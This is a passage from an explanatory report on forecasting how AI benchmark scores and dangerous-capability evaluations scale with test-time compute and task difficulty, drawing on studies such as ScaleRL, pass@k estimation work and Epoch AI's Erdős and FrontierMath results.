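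In practice the evaluator also has to estimate the steepness, which makes prediction harder. A system with a ceiling of 30%, a midpoint of 21 and a steepness of 1.1 scores 1.0%, 3.2% and 9.2% at the three smallest budgets. Each score is within 0.3 percentage points of the score from the system that eventually reaches 100%.

An upward bend gives at best a weak lower limit on the ceiling, and that limit depends on the formula. An S-curve accelerates until it reaches half its ceiling, so if that formula is right, a score of 9.1% that is still accelerating puts the ceiling at 18% or higher. The retry formula multiplied by a ceiling, which Wang and colleagues use for voting, accelerates until 63% of the ceiling, so the same score would put the ceiling at 14% or higher. If many tasks in a benchmark become solvable at about the same budget, the curve can bend upward until just before it stops rising.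 The bend also gives no upper limit on the ceiling, and it doesn't show at what budget the plateau begins.

### ScaleRL

The best test of S-curve forecasts comes from training compute. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on reinforcement learning runs. They fitted the S-curve, with an extra term for the starting score, to a model's accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training. They then combined the methods that did best into a training recipe called ScaleRL.

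In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an eight-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The fitted curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the score levelled off near 65%. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger model's run also matched that run's results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within 1.5 points of one another, and the researchers use two points as their margin of error.

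The predicted ceiling depended on the formula. A power law, which approaches its ceiling without ever accelerating on a linear axis, predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same 50,000 GPU-hours, but 74% without the first 5,000. The S-curve predicted 64.5% either way. However, its fitting procedure searched only for ceilings between 45% and 80%, so it could not have returned 100%.

The successful forecasts covered a doubling and a near-tripling of compute, much less than the tenfold or hundredfold steps people often want to predict at test time. The 50,000 hours also extended beyond the accelerating part of the curve, because the procedure considered only midpoints of up to 40,000 hours. Each point on the curve used 16,000 answers, so sampling error was small. An evaluator with 100 trials at each of three small budgets has none of these advantages.

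Khatri and colleagues also found that early scores can rank methods in the wrong order. When they raised the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. The forecasts worked only for stable recipes. Their starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, as more of the model's answers ran past the length limit. A smooth curve fitted to the earlier scores can't predict this kind of breakdown. Agents at test time could hit similar limits, for example when a run becomes too long to summarise well.

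### Predicting coverage from a few attempts

Independent attempts should be easier to forecast, because only the spread of success rates across problems is uncertain.

The simplest method fits a straight line to coverage against the number of attempts on log axes. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that this method often predicts coverage above 100%. One reason is that a power law may hold only for large numbers of attempts. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. This share is 100% after one attempt and 17% after ten, and a straight line through those two points on log axes predicts 0.5% after 1,000. The true figure is 5.1%, because the second term accounts for only a tenth of the unsolved problems after one attempt but nearly all of them after 1,000.

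Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that can take many shapes depending on two numbers. They fit these numbers to how often the model solved each problem, then average the retry formula over the resulting distribution. They also give most of the attempts to the problems with the fewest successes, since results on easy problems are of little use for predicting coverage after many attempts.

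They tested the method on data with 10,000 attempts per problem, including the data from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues. Its predictions came closest to the true coverage across models and datasets, and for some models its squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. In a simulation with 64 problems and an average of four attempts each, its typical error in predicting coverage after 1,000 attempts was about 0.4 points, or 0.2 when it concentrated the attempts on hard problems. But the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, so the method's main assumption was exactly right.

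Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, examine how much the data show without such an assumption. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on one benchmark, while on another it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the model scores 50% on both, however many problems they contain. With two attempts, coverage is 75% on the first and still 50% on the second. Singh and Singh prove more generally that n attempts per problem usually leave a range of possible values for coverage after more than n attempts. Adding problems makes the measurements more precise, but only more attempts per problem can narrow this range.

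They calculated the range on real data from two Llama 3 models. The table shows what 16 attempts per problem reveal about coverage after 1,000, even with an unlimited number of problems of the same kind:

| Benchmark and model size | Coverage after 16 attempts | Possible coverage after 1,000 | Actual coverage after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 8 billion parameters | 66.9% | 83.2–99.9% | 93.3% |
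| Competition mathematics, 70 billion | 80.7% | 92.5–100% | 96.9% |
| Grade-school mathematics, 70 billion | 99.2% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% |
| Programming contests, 70 billion | 15.8% | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% |

With 64 attempts per problem, all four ranges shrink to about 0.2 points or less, so forecasts for a budget 16 times larger can be accurate if each problem gets enough attempts. But a real benchmark adds sampling error. In simulated tests of the smaller model with 16 attempts per problem, a deliberately cautious 95% interval typically ran from 58% to 100%.

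Singh and Singh also checked beta-distribution forecasts based on 64 attempts per problem. For the same four cases, the forecasts of coverage after 1,000 attempts were off by 2.2, 1.3, 0.2 and 4.2 points. Even the 0.2-point miss would matter to someone who needs high reliability, because the forecast was that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved and the actual figure was about 0.2%.

A beta distribution can't predict a ceiling below 100%, because it gives every problem some chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues simulate a benchmark where half the problems have a 30% success rate and the other half are impossible. Coverage can never exceed 50%, but with too few attempts per problem their method can't distinguish impossible problems from hard ones, so it overestimates coverage. In the programming data, the larger model failed all 10,000 attempts at 87 of the 140 problems, which could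 likewise be impossible or just very hard. Coverage after 1,000 attempts is 28.7% if those problems are impossible, and about 32% if Singh and Singh allow each a small chance of success.

Forecasting only a few runs ahead is easier. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) tested 16 models on programming problems and reported that two runs predicted coverage after five runs to within 2.3 points on average, and three runs to within 1.5. These errors somewhat understate the difficulty of forecasting, because the two or three runs were among the five.

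All these methods assume independent attempts, so they don't apply to an agent that reads error messages and revises its work. Forecasts for long agent runs have to be based on data from such runs.

### Cutting a run short and announcing a smaller budget

Curves taken from single long runs, like those of McFadyen and colleagues, can mislead a forecaster if the agent would have worked differently with a smaller budget. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) relates this kind of curve to the older theory of anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever the user stops them. An agent may not have one ready. Suppose it knows it has 10 million tokens and spends the first two million reading a codebase. If the evaluator stops the run at one million, the score is zero. If the agent had known it had only one million, it might have tried a quick fix that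 works 10% of the time. An S-curve fitted to the long run could therefore have a different ceiling from one fitted to separate runs, each with its own budget.

Some agents hardly adapt to their budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a standard agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 13.8 searches when allowed 30, and 14.2 when allowed 100. For that agent, the two ways of drawing the curve should give nearly the same result up to 30 searches. Agents that kept track of their budget changed their search strategy to suit it, so their curves could differ more. Agents may also plan badly. *BAGEN* (2026) found that they more often underestimate than overestimate how much more budget a task needs, and that agents that are good at solving tasks are not necessarily good at estimating this.

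To forecast results at 10 million tokens, an evaluator should tell the agent that it has 10 million and stop some runs early, so that the observed part is the real beginning of a long run. Runs with an announced budget of one million show how well the system serves a user limited to that many tokens.

A long run may also succeed because of its early reasoning, or simply because it had enough tokens. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) separates these explanations by cutting a model's reasoning at various points, letting it continue for up to 1,024 more reasoning tokens, and comparing its success rate with that of fresh attempts given the same total. If a run cut at 3,000 tokens succeeds 75% of the time when continued, and fresh attempts with about 4,000 tokens do too, the first 3,000 tokens gave no special advantage. If the fresh attempts succeed only 25% of the time, the earlier reasoning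 helped. Each cut had four continuations, so each estimated success rate can change only in steps of 25 percentage points.

### Projecting dangerous capabilities

Forecasts matter most where a large budget could make a model dangerous. Noam Brown proposes that evaluators plot performance against compute. He also proposes that developers update their preparedness frameworks, their policies for managing dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic use at high compute. According to lecture slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026), safety evaluations typically cost less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. The slides conclude that safety evaluations should project the effects of test-time compute.

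Projecting from $100 to $10 million means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000, whereas the largest ScaleRL forecast covered a factor of less than three. Suppose one unit of compute in the S-curve example costs $10, so the evaluator's $100 buys 10 units. At $10 million, one system succeeds almost every time and the other 30% of the time. A projection would have to include both results, and lower ones in case the curve levels off sooner. This wide range is still more useful than a single score of 8% or 9%, because it shows that near-certain success at high compute has not been ruled out.

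Ruling out success at a larger budget is even harder when every cheap run fails. After 100 failures at $100 each, the success rate could still be as high as 3% per run, and an attacker with $10 million can afford 100,000 runs. Even a rate of one in 100,000 would give that attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%, an evaluator who assumes independent retries would need about 2.8 million failed runs at $100 each, costing $284 million. Testing directly with runs at $10 million each would take 29 failures and cost about the same. If longer runs build on their earlier work, testing with $100 runs would also underestimate the danger.

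Showing that a model is safe at larger budgets by counting successes takes too much compute. Measuring partial progress gives more information per run. If agents complete 5 of 32 steps of a simulated attack and always stop at the sixth, evaluators can study that step directly. If the agents get a little further with every increase in budget, a low success rate is much less reassuring.

### Minimum informative budgets

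To tell whether a test budget is large enough, AISI wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve in repeated runs, has stopped rising with more compute. It is also developing methods to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs. It describes both projects as work in progress.

In the S-curve example, this check would correctly reject a budget of 10 units, since both scores are still rising. Confirming a plateau takes far more compute. McFadyen and colleagues count a system as flat when its score grows by less than one point per tenfold increase in compute. By that rule, the system with the 30% ceiling is flat at about 2,900 units and the other at about 33,000, roughly 100 and 330 times their respective midpoints. The check can therefore keep evaluators from stopping too soon, but they can't use it to predict how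 much compute they will need.

A curve can also be flat because it has not begun to rise. AISI's long simulated attack took at least 30 million tokens to complete. Success rates at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens would all have been zero, which an evaluator could have mistaken for a plateau.

An apparent plateau sometimes disappears with more data. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, on the blog joelbkr, researchers at METR describe a case from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks. They expected the gains from repeated attempts to level off, and the curve perhaps flattened slightly between 12 and 20 attempts. When they collected more data, the line stayed straight on a log axis. Single long attempts did typically level off, so a plateau in one long run would have poorly predicted what many shorter runs could achieve.

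### Measuring beyond the midpoint

A few runs at a large budget can reveal more about a ceiling than many runs at a small one. The next table shows how many runs it takes to distinguish the two systems in the S-curve example at a single budget. The run counts are based on a 2.5% chance of rejecting the 100% ceiling when it is correct and a 20% chance of failing to reject it when the true ceiling is 30%.

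| Budget per run (units) | Runs needed | Total compute (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63,000 | 190,000 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| 30 | 190 | 5,800 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |

Twenty-five runs at 100 units use about a tenth of the compute of 2,400 runs at 10 units. The calculation assumes that one of the two curves is correct. An evaluator who doesn't know the curve's shape needs runs at several budgets. Wang and colleagues find the ceiling in their formula hard to determine, and suggest making a very large number of attempts to see where the score settles.

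Evaluators can test a forecast by leaving out the largest budget, predicting its result from the smaller ones and publishing the error. Khatri and colleagues tested their curves this way. Singh and Singh recommend that reports also separate direct measurements from the full range of results compatible with the data, and both from forecasts that depend on a particular formula. A forecast that succeeds over one tenfold increase in budget is some evidence for a forecast over the next, but it can't rule out a ceiling just beyond the tested range.

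An evaluator should save the largest runs for the benchmark problems that smaller runs left unsolved, since only those can raise coverage further. Suppose 20 problems remain unsolved at 10 million tokens, and the evaluator gives each one five runs of 100 million tokens. If all 100 runs fail, the average success rate on those problems at that budget is probably below 3%. If several succeed, coverage can still rise above its earlier plateau.

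## Predicting results on harder problems

Harder problems can change the budget at which a compute curve starts to rise, its steepness and its ceiling. An evaluator therefore needs a rule for how the curve changes with difficulty to predict results on twenty-hour tasks from a curve measured on two-hour tasks.

Researchers have found evidence for two rules relating a task's length to the compute needed to solve it, and the resulting forecasts differ widely. Under the first, the tokens needed for a solution grow roughly in proportion to the task's length, so a larger budget makes up for harder problems. Under the second, the chance of success falls exponentially with length, and the tokens needed soon exceed any feasible budget.

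### The tokens in a successful run

AISI compared token use with human working time on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag challenges. For each task, it took the successful run with the fewest tokens from any model. Token counts in these runs grew as human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, and one that takes ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many.

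AISI suggests that the work a task requires sets this minimum, since even the runs that used the least compute follow the trend. But individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and AISI expects that the minimum may fall as models improve.

AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures rise faster than the fitted exponent implies. With an exponent of 1, an hour-long task should take 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the rule of thumb gives about 1,000 times as many. It may describe typical runs rather than those that use the fewest tokens.

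Only solved tasks can appear in such data. Suppose a third of all ten-hour tasks need 20 million tokens, a third need 200 million and a third need 2 billion. If AISI stops every run at 50 million, only the first third appears on the chart, and ten-hour tasks seem to need 20 million tokens. Tasks that no model can solve at any budget never appear. Long tasks are left out more often than short ones, so the trend looks flatter than it is. A smaller bias makes the trend look steeper. Many runs solve a short task, so the one that used the fewest tokens is an extreme case, while a long task may have only one successful run.

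AISI's time horizons imply that dependable success takes more tokens, since doubling the 80% horizon takes about three times as many (an exponent of 1.5 to 1.7). This is compatible with the finding based on the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, because failures also affect the horizons.

### Success rates that fall exponentially

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five DeepSeek models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on problems whose size they could set exactly. The four tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, finding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and looking up an item in a list. They gave the models 100 problems of each size, with up to 500 items.

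The chance of a correct answer fell approximately as

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)·e^(−n/ν),

where n is the size of the problem, p₀ is the success rate on the very smallest problems and p∞ is the rate on very large ones, which can be about 50% when a model can guess between two answers. The decay scale ν is the size over which the part above p∞ shrinks to 37% of its value. On addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest.

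If p₀ is 100% and p∞ is zero, the success rate is e^(−n/ν), and retrying independently until a perfect verifier accepts an answer takes e^(n/ν) attempts on average. The last column below shows how much compute one successful run would use if its tokens grew in proportion to problem size.

| Problem size | Chance per attempt | Attempts needed on average | Tokens in one successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
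| 3ν | 5% | 20 | 1 unit |
| 6ν | 0.25% | 400 | 2 units |
| 12ν | 0.0006% | 160,000 | 4 units |

Each doubling of the problem size squares the number of attempts needed. An evaluator who found that 20 attempts were enough at 3ν, and allowed 40 or even 100 at 6ν, would most likely see only failures.

Both patterns appeared in the same experiment. Among correct answers, output length grew only as a power of problem size. On the look-up task, for example, doubling the size lengthened the output by 43–48%. Successful runs on large problems were therefore still fairly short, but very rare.

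When the success rate decays exponentially with problem length, using a better model can help more than greatly increasing the number of attempts. On addition, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the decay scale ν by about 1.6. A problem that was 12 decay scales long for the old model is about 7.4 long for the new one, which reduces the average number of attempts needed to solve it from about 160,000 to 1,700.

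The experiment covers one family of small, fairly old models on simple tasks. With 100 problems at each size, Laber and colleagues also couldn't measure success rates far below 1%, so the bottom rows of the table are extrapolated. But newer models show a similar decline on a different task. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that each added instruction multiplied the chance of following all of them by a constant between 0.721 and 0.977, depending on the model. At those rates, ten added instructions would reduce success to between 4% and 79% of its starting value.

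*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) fits both laws to frontier models. Project Euler is a website of mathematics problems that people usually solve by writing a program. The dataset has 3,840 attempts at 50 recent problems, and Holmes and Schmitt measured difficulty by the average of the five fastest human solving times. They wanted to test the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that, as proofs get longer, the amount of search needed grows far more for AI systems than for people.

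The token counts suggested the opposite. Tokens per correct answer, including those spent on failed attempts, grew more slowly than human time for 20 of 25 model configurations. For GPT-5.4, the exponent was 0.64. However, the fit used only problems that a model solved in at least half of its attempts. The exponent for GPT-5.4 rose to 0.75 when Holmes and Schmitt lowered this threshold to a quarter, and fell to 0.51 when they raised it to three quarters. They could not lower it to zero, because the number of tokens per correct answer is infinite for a problem that a model never solves.

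Exponential decay also described the success rates reasonably well. In the fit for GPT-5.4, the chance of success halves with every additional four hours a problem takes people. If a problem takes people forty hours rather than four, the fit to token counts implies 4.4 times as many tokens per correct answer, while the fit to success rates implies that the average number of attempts needed rises from two to about 1,000. There is too little data to tell which forecast is right, since only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than the strongest models' 50% time horizons. Holmes and Schmitt also left groups of problems with no successes out of the exponential fit, which may make the decline look gentler than it is.

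### Splitting a problem into checked pieces

Suppose a model has to add a list of numbers 12 decay scales long. It could divide the list into 24 parts, each half a decay scale long, and solve each part correctly 61% of the time. The chance that all 24 subtotals are right is 0.61 to the 24th power, or 0.0006%, so splitting the problem hasn't yet improved the odds.

If each subtotal can be checked reliably, the model can keep the correct ones and redo only the wrong ones, which takes an average of 1.65 attempts per subtotal. About 40 short attempts then replace 160,000 long ones, and the compute needed grows in proportion to the length of the list. The gain comes from keeping finished work, as in the milestone model.

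Even with only two subproblems, having to solve both in the same attempt lowers the chance of success. Suppose a model solves each subproblem 10% of the time, independently. After ten attempts at the complete problem, the chance that at least one attempt got both right is 9.6%. If the model could keep each correct answer it found, the chance of having both after ten attempts would be 42%.

Liu and colleagues work out how good the checks have to be. Let N be the number of steps, R the maximum number of attempts per step, ρ the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α the highest share of accepted results that are wrong. As long as these limits hold whenever the earlier steps are right,

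chance that every step is right ≥ [(1 − ρᴿ)·(1 − α)]ᴺ.

Increasing R makes the system less likely to run out of attempts, but it doesn't reduce α. To guarantee a 95% chance of getting all 100 steps right, at most about one in 2,000 accepted results can be wrong. For 1,000 steps, the limit is about one in 20,000, so longer problems need more accurate checks as well as more of them.

In one example, a task has 100 steps, a check on each step rejects half of all attempts, and at most one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the system completes every step correctly more than 95% of the time and uses fewer than 200 attempts on average. If the check rejects only wrong results, the same model without checks would complete all 100 steps correctly about once in 10³⁰ runs.

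A more precise check may use more compute or reject more correct results, and either increases the total compute needed. Liu and colleagues didn't test these guarantees directly, because they selected whole answers to subproblems and continued even when the selection failed.

Software with thorough tests often meets the conditions for this approach because an engineer can divide a program into modules and test each one. Proof checkers reduce α further, to practically zero. But a mathematician or model working on an open problem usually doesn't know in advance which intermediate results will lead to a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds discovering the right lemma much harder than proving it. A proof checker can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will help solve the problem. So even with perfect checks, an open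 problem may not break down into easy steps.

### Epoch AI's test on open Erdős problems

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, tested models on unsolved problems. From the 652 problems then open on the site, Bloom chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting. A problem qualified only if any solution to it would be worth a paper in a high-level journal had a person found it. The resulting benchmark has 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026.

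Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers. To succeed, it had to produce a proof or disproof that passed a Lean proof checker.

| Model | Conjectures resolved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release version) | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 | 0% |
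| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |

Zero successes in 68 attempts are compatible with an average success rate of up to about 4%, so the gap between Astra and any one of the other models may be due to chance.

A pricing error revealed a small part of Astra's curve. Astra cost more per token than Epoch AI had assumed, so its unsuccessful attempts continued until they had cost $545–572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less. At actual prices, Astra had resolved no conjectures by $200, two by $300 and three by about $550. This is too little data to show a bend, and Astra might have worked differently if it had been told its true budget.

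They also made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets or a different agent set-up:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Astra could solve a few of the problems nearly every time and most of them rarely or never. If its 3% score meant a 3% chance on each problem, the probability of six successes in six attempts at problem 74 would be less than one in a billion. The 172 failures suggest that its average success rate on the other 56 problems was below 2% at the budgets used.

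The additional attempts were also expensive. The benchmark run resolved two conjectures for roughly $20,000, or $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and resolved five, so the three further solutions cost about $67,000 each. Some of that money was spent re-solving the same problems, and a systematic search could cost less per solution.

Requiring a formal proof probably lowers the scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, while a later formal version took 1.2 million lines of Lean. Most of the extra length came from deriving a known result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a correct argument and still run out of money before formalising it.

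According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Less than two months earlier, Astra had scored 3%. But the 25% includes solutions by anyone, with any model and any budget, so it isn't a score that one system achieved for $300 per problem.

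### Announced solutions and unreported failures

Epoch AI designed the test partly in response to a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Tao argued most evidence about AI and open problems had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Developers announce successes but not failures, so outsiders don't know how many problems a system attempted. They often don't know the number of attempts or the compute used either. Tao also said that mathematicians may have guided the systems, and that parts of the solutions may already have been in the literature.

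OpenAI's announcements in August and October 2026 show why the missing figures matter. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, 2026), released in August, presented a selection of ten results. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reported that OpenAI put the cost of each at less than $2,000 but did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. At $2,000 per problem, each solution would have cost $2,000 if OpenAI had tried only ten problems, but $40,000 if it had tried 200. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, an expert compares this omission to a lottery winner mentioning only the price of the winning ticket.

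For the October release, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups of results. That is a success rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems.

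Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts used as much compute as the successful ones, counting them brings the total for each result to about 11 attempts' worth of compute, or about 32 hours of thinking and $1,100 to $11,000. The true figure could be higher, because a model may work longest on the problems it never solves. The average also leaves out at least one major result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which OpenAI says did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more than three hours.

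Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's announced results in mathematics an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions. Unreported failures don't make that proof less valid, but readers need to know about them to estimate the chance that AI will solve the next problem, or how that chance rises with compute.

### Whether solved problems are typical

Mathematicians usually judge the difficulty of an open problem by how many people have tried and failed to solve it. This is only a rough guide to how much compute a model will need. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famously difficult problem may be solvable with a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

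The problems that models solve first are probably the ones that are easier than their reputation suggests. Suppose 1,000 open problems have the same reputation for difficulty. Fifty have a short proof that people overlooked, which a model finds in 80% of attempts. The other 950 need new ideas, and the model solves each of them in one attempt out of 1,000.

| Attempts per problem | Solved with an overlooked short proof | Solved with new ideas | Total |
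|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| 10 | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| 100 | 50 | 90 | 140 |

After one attempt at each problem, the model has solved 41 respected problems, and ten times the compute adds only 18 more. Nearly all of the first 41 were easier than they looked, so anyone who took them as typical would wrongly expect a few more attempts to solve most of the rest.

The Erdős problems somewhat support this picture. Bloom writes that many of the problems AI solved earlier were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. Problem 74 was important enough for Bloom's list, yet its disproof is elementary, and Astra found one in every attempt, once for $47. Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open, but Astra disproved it for only $405 in one attempt.

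AI has solved well-studied problems as well as neglected ones. Bloom names three, including the unit-distance problem, that were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. The October release included solutions to 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. If OpenAI posed all 500, its model solved 18% of them, twice its rate on the 4,000 problems overall. A problem's importance may therefore have little to do with how difficult it is for a model. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples, which are often easier to check than general proofs, among the 372 results.

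Problems with known short proofs are much easier for current systems. First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages, and expert reviewers graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, an agent system built on Astra, answered nine for $1,888, about 50 times as much. Astra's success rate was 70% at less than $4 per problem, compared with 3% at up to $300 per problem on Bloom's set. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because First Proof's reviewers accepted ordinary written proofs and every problem was known to be solvable.

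### The record on FrontierMath

FrontierMath's history is a strong reason not to assume that hard problems will stay out of reach. Its hardest set, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, reported in September 2026 that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra had since reached 97.6%.

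| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | Revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Revised |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Revised |

The scores for GPT-5.2 Pro come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and those for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 come from its *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the early and late scores are not strictly comparable. Some correct early answers may have been marked wrong. But the corrections can't explain the whole rise, because scores had already increased about sixfold on the original version and rose again on the revised one.

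Repeated runs in 2025 gave little sign that newer models would solve nearly all of the 48 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight in at least one. All the models tested up to then had solved nine between them, or 19%. Someone who had studied only these models could reasonably have expected coverage to level off far below 100%.

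Larger budgets contributed too. GPT-5.2 Pro, which uses more compute per question than the standard model, scored 31%, while standard GPT-5.2 at its xhigh setting scored 17%. Later models also differed in their training and in how many tokens they typically used. The rise from 5% to 97.6% therefore reflects changes in both models and budgets, and it doesn't show what the best model of July 2025 would have scored with a thousand times the compute.

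The same holds for famous open problems. Leech and colleagues describe a proof, from the October release, that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions, a version of a question David Hilbert posed. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. Earlier systems had not solved these problems, so the set of problems within reach has clearly grown. But Fable 5 scored 0% on the Erdős benchmark, and Astra scored 3% despite its nearly perfect score on Tier 4.

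Evaluators would have to test the same model on different problems and at different budgets to find out how its curve changes with difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom propose part of this experiment, which is to measure how the number of solved Erdős problems grows with the budget per attempt and with the number of attempts. The 51 problems still open at the end of October would be the most informative to include.
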